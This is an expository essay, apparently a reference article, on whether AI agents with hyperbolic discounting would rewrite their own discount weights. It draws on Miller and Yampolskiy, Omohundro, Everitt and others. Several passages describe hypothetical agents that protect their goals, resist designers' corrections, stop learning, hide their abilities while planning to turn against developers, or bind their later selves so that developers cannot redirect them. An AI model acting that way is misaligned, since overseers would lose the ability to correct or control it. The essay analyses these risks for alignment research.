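Miller and Yampolskiy propose a repair for an agent that weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t). The agent changes the weight to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the change. The table shows the effect on Tuesday if the agent makes the change on Monday. It also shows an agent that faces an unknown hazard and updates on having survived.

| Agent on Tuesday | Weights for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday | Values of 16 and 30 | Choice |
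|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 16 and 15 | takes the 16 |
| Repaired on Monday | 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 8 and 10 | waits |
| Updates on survival, k = 1 | 1, 2/3, 1/2 | 16 and 20 | waits |

The updating agent's weights after m days are (1 + m)/(1 + t + m), which are 1 + m times the repaired agent's weights. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change any choices, so the two agents behave the same way unless other evidence arrives. Suppose both learn on Tuesday that nothing threatens the offer. The updating agent would stop discounting and turn down even 25 that day for the 30 on Wednesday. The repaired agent would still take the 25, because its discounting never depended on a hazard.

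The result of the repair depends on when the agent makes it. If it waits until Tuesday, when m is 0, the repair makes the agent's preference for the 16 permanent.

A repaired agent also becomes more patient as time passes. On the day of the rewrite, it prefers any immediate payment above 15 to a payment of 30 the next day. Nine days after the rewrite, the immediate payment has to exceed 27.3, and after 99 days, 29.7. This happens because the agent keeps the weights it gave to future days at the time of the rewrite, when it weighted consecutive distant days almost equally.

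### Why a capable agent would make the change

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to protect their utility functions unless something explicitly counteracts this tendency, because a later self with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. Omohundro's example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a chess robot that resists being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

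To protect its present goal, a hyperbolic discounter would have to change its discount formula, because it cannot keep both 1/(1 + t) and Monday's ranking. Protecting the goal is therefore a reason to modify its weights, even though it may seem to favor leaving them unchanged.

Miller and Yampolskiy reach the same conclusion from an exception that Omohundro allowed. An agent might change its utility function to influence other agents, for instance by making a threat credible, and they point out that an inconsistent agent's later selves are, in a sense, other agents. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the general rule that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects to be better off as judged by its current one. Most such changes benefit the agent only if other agents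 can at least partly observe them. A later self doesn't need to observe the change, because the rewrite acts on it directly.

In the running example, a sophisticated agent on Monday expects a value of 8 if it leaves its weights alone and 10 if it rewrites them, so it would give up almost 2 in value to rewrite them. A naive agent expects to keep to its plan anyway, so it sees no gain from a rewrite and leaves its weights alone.

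Two formal results support Omohundro's claim about protecting goals, but neither covers a hyperbolic discounter. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proves that an agent that changes itself only for a strict improvement will not change its utility function or its discounting. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves that a suitably designed agent will still act optimally by its original utility function after any change it makes to itself. Both assume a constant discount factor γ. In Hibbard's proof, the value the agent gives the future today is γ times the value it will give that same future tomorrow. No single factor relates these two values when hyperbolic weights restart each day.

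Everitt and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of agents. A realistic agent would make the repair, because it foresees how a change will affect its later actions and judges the results by its current utility function. An ignorant agent overlooks the effect of a change on its later actions, so it is indifferent to changes and may damage itself by accident. A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. In their example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. A hedonistic agent that could edit its discount weights would have no reason to preserve Monday's ranking.

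Many trained agents are not realistic in this sense. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), agents that learn without a model of their environment do not evaluate future scenarios by their current utility function. Such agents, including those trained with Q-learning, do not predict how changing themselves would affect their later policy, so they would not reason their way to the repair. They might still learn it by trial and error, as pigeons learned to bind themselves, if training often offered the rewrite as an action and credited it using Monday's weights.

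A commenter on the online essay *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* expects self-modifying rational agents to quickly correct their discounting wherever it hinders their goals. The commenter compares them to investors, who reportedly lengthen their horizons 10 to 100 times after a little education. But a longer horizon makes investors more patient, not necessarily more consistent. They may also have wanted long-term returns all along and misjudged how to get them.

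### Why it might leave its weights alone

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an agent might not remove the inconsistency, at least at first. The simplest is that it can't. Its developers may have blocked changes to its utility function, perhaps because they believed they had got it right. A trained network may also have no separate discount function to edit, since its choices over time may depend on many parameters that also do other things. For agents produced by gradient-based training, this inability seems the most important of the six reasons. Such an agent might still write itself instructions that have much the same effect. Continued training with hyperbolic weights that restart at every action would also work against the repair.

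An agent may also dislike changing itself. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine someone who wants to marry a very charitable person but is unhappy that such people often put strangers before their families. They might refuse to edit out their own unhappiness because it would change too much of who they are. Miller and Yampolskiy also argue that an agent cannot, by definition, approve of a later choice that its current weights rank lower. The two claims are compatible because the agent can disapprove of taking the 16 and dislike the rewrite even more. In the running example, that dislike would have to outweigh a gain of 2.

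The agent may give up less by binding its later self in some other way. On Monday, a guaranteed 25 on Wednesday is worth 8.33 to the agent, while leaving the choice open is worth 8 and rewriting its weights is worth 10. The guarantee is better if the agent must give up at least 1.67 more to carry out the rewrite than to arrange the guarantee. Miller and Yampolskiy describe harsher methods, such as reducing the later self's intelligence, resources or information. The later self might then follow the old plan because it knows that its better-informed past self chose it. They concede that this could lead to bad decisions, and that it fails when the later self may face too many different situations for the earlier self to leave instructions. A rewrite avoids this problem because it fixes only the weights and leaves the agent free to respond to new information.

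An agent might postpone the repair to conceal its abilities or to save time. If it plans to turn against its developers once it is strong enough, it might hide its ability to change itself. Its discounting is then a minor problem compared with its plan. Miller and Yampolskiy's concern about time applies during an extremely rapid increase in an AI's intelligence. Because the universe is expanding, even a few nanoseconds spent on the repair could put some distant resources permanently out of reach.

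Hyperbolic discounting can itself delay the rewrite. Suppose the rewrite takes 1 unit of effort, and until it is done the agent uses 0.4 units a day on other ways to bind itself. With k = 1, rewriting today counts as 1, while waiting until tomorrow counts as 0.4 plus half of 1, or 0.9. An agent that always trusts itself to do it tomorrow will never do it. A sophisticated agent, which foresees its own delays, waits three days at most, because a four-day delay counts as 1.03, more than rewriting today.

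The last reason is that the repaired weights depend on the time since the rewrite, and under relativity that time has no absolute measure. Clocks run at different rates for observers who move at very different speeds or sit in very different gravitational fields. Suppose a repaired agent sends a copy on a fast journey, and when they meet again nine days have passed for the original and one for the copy. Both are then offered 16 now or 20 tomorrow. The original values the 20 at 10/11 of its size, or 18.2, and waits. The copy values it at 2/3, or 13.3, and takes the 16.

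An agent could lose track of time, for example if someone restored it from an old backup or erased its memory. If it then took m to be 0, its preferences would start reversing again. It could instead adopt exponential weights, which don't require it to track time. With γ = 2/3, it would rank Tuesday's and Wednesday's payments as it did on Monday, but it would be less patient about later payments than its Monday self wanted.

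### Is a reversal irrational?

If a reversal is irrational, an agent has another reason to remove it. Miller and colleagues expect an advanced AI to make itself rational, because a rational agent achieves more in almost any situation. The ordinary definition of rationality in economics does not rule out reversals, but many economists and philosophers hold that only exponential discounting is rational.

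Callender rejects this view, but first he builds the best argument for it that he can, using the three properties that Halevy distinguished. In this argument, preferences should be time-consistent because others can exploit an agent that reverses them, and time-invariant because a date is an arbitrary reason to value something more or less. Preferences with both properties are stationary, and stationarity, with some standard assumptions, makes discounting exponential.

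Callender objects first that a reversal can be exploited only by someone who knows that the agent will change its mind and at what prices, and an agent may reasonably expect never to meet such a person. He also objects that time consistency ties people to earlier selves who knew less or had other tastes. It would seem strange to buy a bright orange car only because one had preferred that color ten years earlier. He cites a field experiment in rural Nigeria in which Janssens, Kramer and Swart found that 43.4 percent of people violated time consistency. Only about half of these also violated stationarity. The rest tended to be short of cash after unexpected losses of income, and Callender suggests that changing one's mind after such a loss may be rational.

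He objects to time invariance because the passage of time always brings other changes, such as ageing. We could remove all of these changes to isolate a pure preference about time, but a being with that preference would be so unlike us that the preference could tell us little about how to choose.

Callender anticipates the best reply, which is that exponential discounting may be the right standard wherever circumstances and tastes hardly change, as when someone sets an alarm for the next morning. He grants this but suspects that such cases are rare. They may be more common for AI agents, which do not age and can keep the same parameters throughout a task. In the 16-or-30 example, the agent learns nothing between Monday and Tuesday, and its tastes change only because its discount weights restart. If it pays a trader to swap the rewards and then swap them back, it ends up worse off by both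 days' weights. But without a trader, Tuesday's choice is a mistake only by Monday's weights, and the reply includes no reason to favor those over Tuesday's.

Other philosophers would remove the inconsistency by giving up discounting. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, agrees that if discounting is permissible, non-exponential discounting is too, but thinks we should not discount, which means γ = 1 and never causes a reversal. Smartt (2023), in *Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting*, defends the principle that preferences should not be arbitrary and denies that it applies only to pure time preferences.

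Callender (2023) later offered a different argument for the exponential standard in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, deriving stationarity from the idea that timing in itself should not matter. The preprint, *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, distinguishes a reward's position relative to the present from its calendar date, and the derivation requires neutrality about both.

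Whether taking the 16 would be irrational matters more for what developers should aim for than for what an agent will do. A sophisticated agent would rewrite its weights on Monday to get the 30 either way.

### Consequences for alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. Miller and Yampolskiy observe that an inconsistent AI is not even aligned with its own later self, and they urge programmers to choose a consistent utility function if they can. An AI that removed the inconsistency itself would agree with its later self but be no closer to what people want. If it wanted something harmful when it rewrote itself, it would go on wanting it and be better at carrying out its plans.

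An agent able and willing to freeze its weights might also be harder to correct. Everitt and colleagues argue that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to fix a mistake in its utility function. If the designers meant its utility function to change as it learned what people value, it will want to stop learning. A correction from outside and a shift in its own weights would both make the agent's later self pursue something else, so an agent that would freeze its weights would probably have a reason to resist correction too. The argument assumes that the agent knows what each change would do, and a real agent may not.

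Binding a later self can obstruct developers even if the agent has no wish to resist them. Suppose that on Monday the agent signs an enforceable contract to receive 25 on Wednesday instead of 16 on Tuesday. On Tuesday its developers need money and tell it to take the 16. The agent may be willing to obey, but the contract prevents it. If the agent has instead reduced its later self's intelligence or information, the developers have a less capable system.

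Developers may also make an agent short-sighted on purpose, to keep it from pursuing long-term plans. Whether it stays short-sighted may depend on its discount function. An exponential discounter with a low γ has no reason to change its weights, because its later selves already rank rewards as it does. A steep hyperbolic discounter does have a reason, and it would grow more patient after making the change. Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which always looks one step ahead and waits forever for a growing reward, could freeze its weights at the first step and collect the reward at the second. It would then give no weight to anything after that.

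Weights fixed by date may have odd effects even when they are consistent. *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* considers an agent that discounts by 10 percent a year from a fixed date. After about 70 years, the agent gives the present only about a thousandth of the weight it gives the starting date. If it thought time travel had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being possible, it might do best to search for a way back. One commenter replied that this probability is far too high, and another that a huge prize does not justify the search unless searching makes success more likely. The essay proposes that developers keep reducing the weight on the past and compensate the agent for anything it loses by the change, so that it has no reason to resist.

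For self-modification, a low γ may therefore be a safer way to keep an agent short-sighted than steep hyperbolic discounting. But a low γ doesn't protect against selection across episodes. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, this selection made agents with γ = 0 more far-sighted, although none of them rewrote its own weights.
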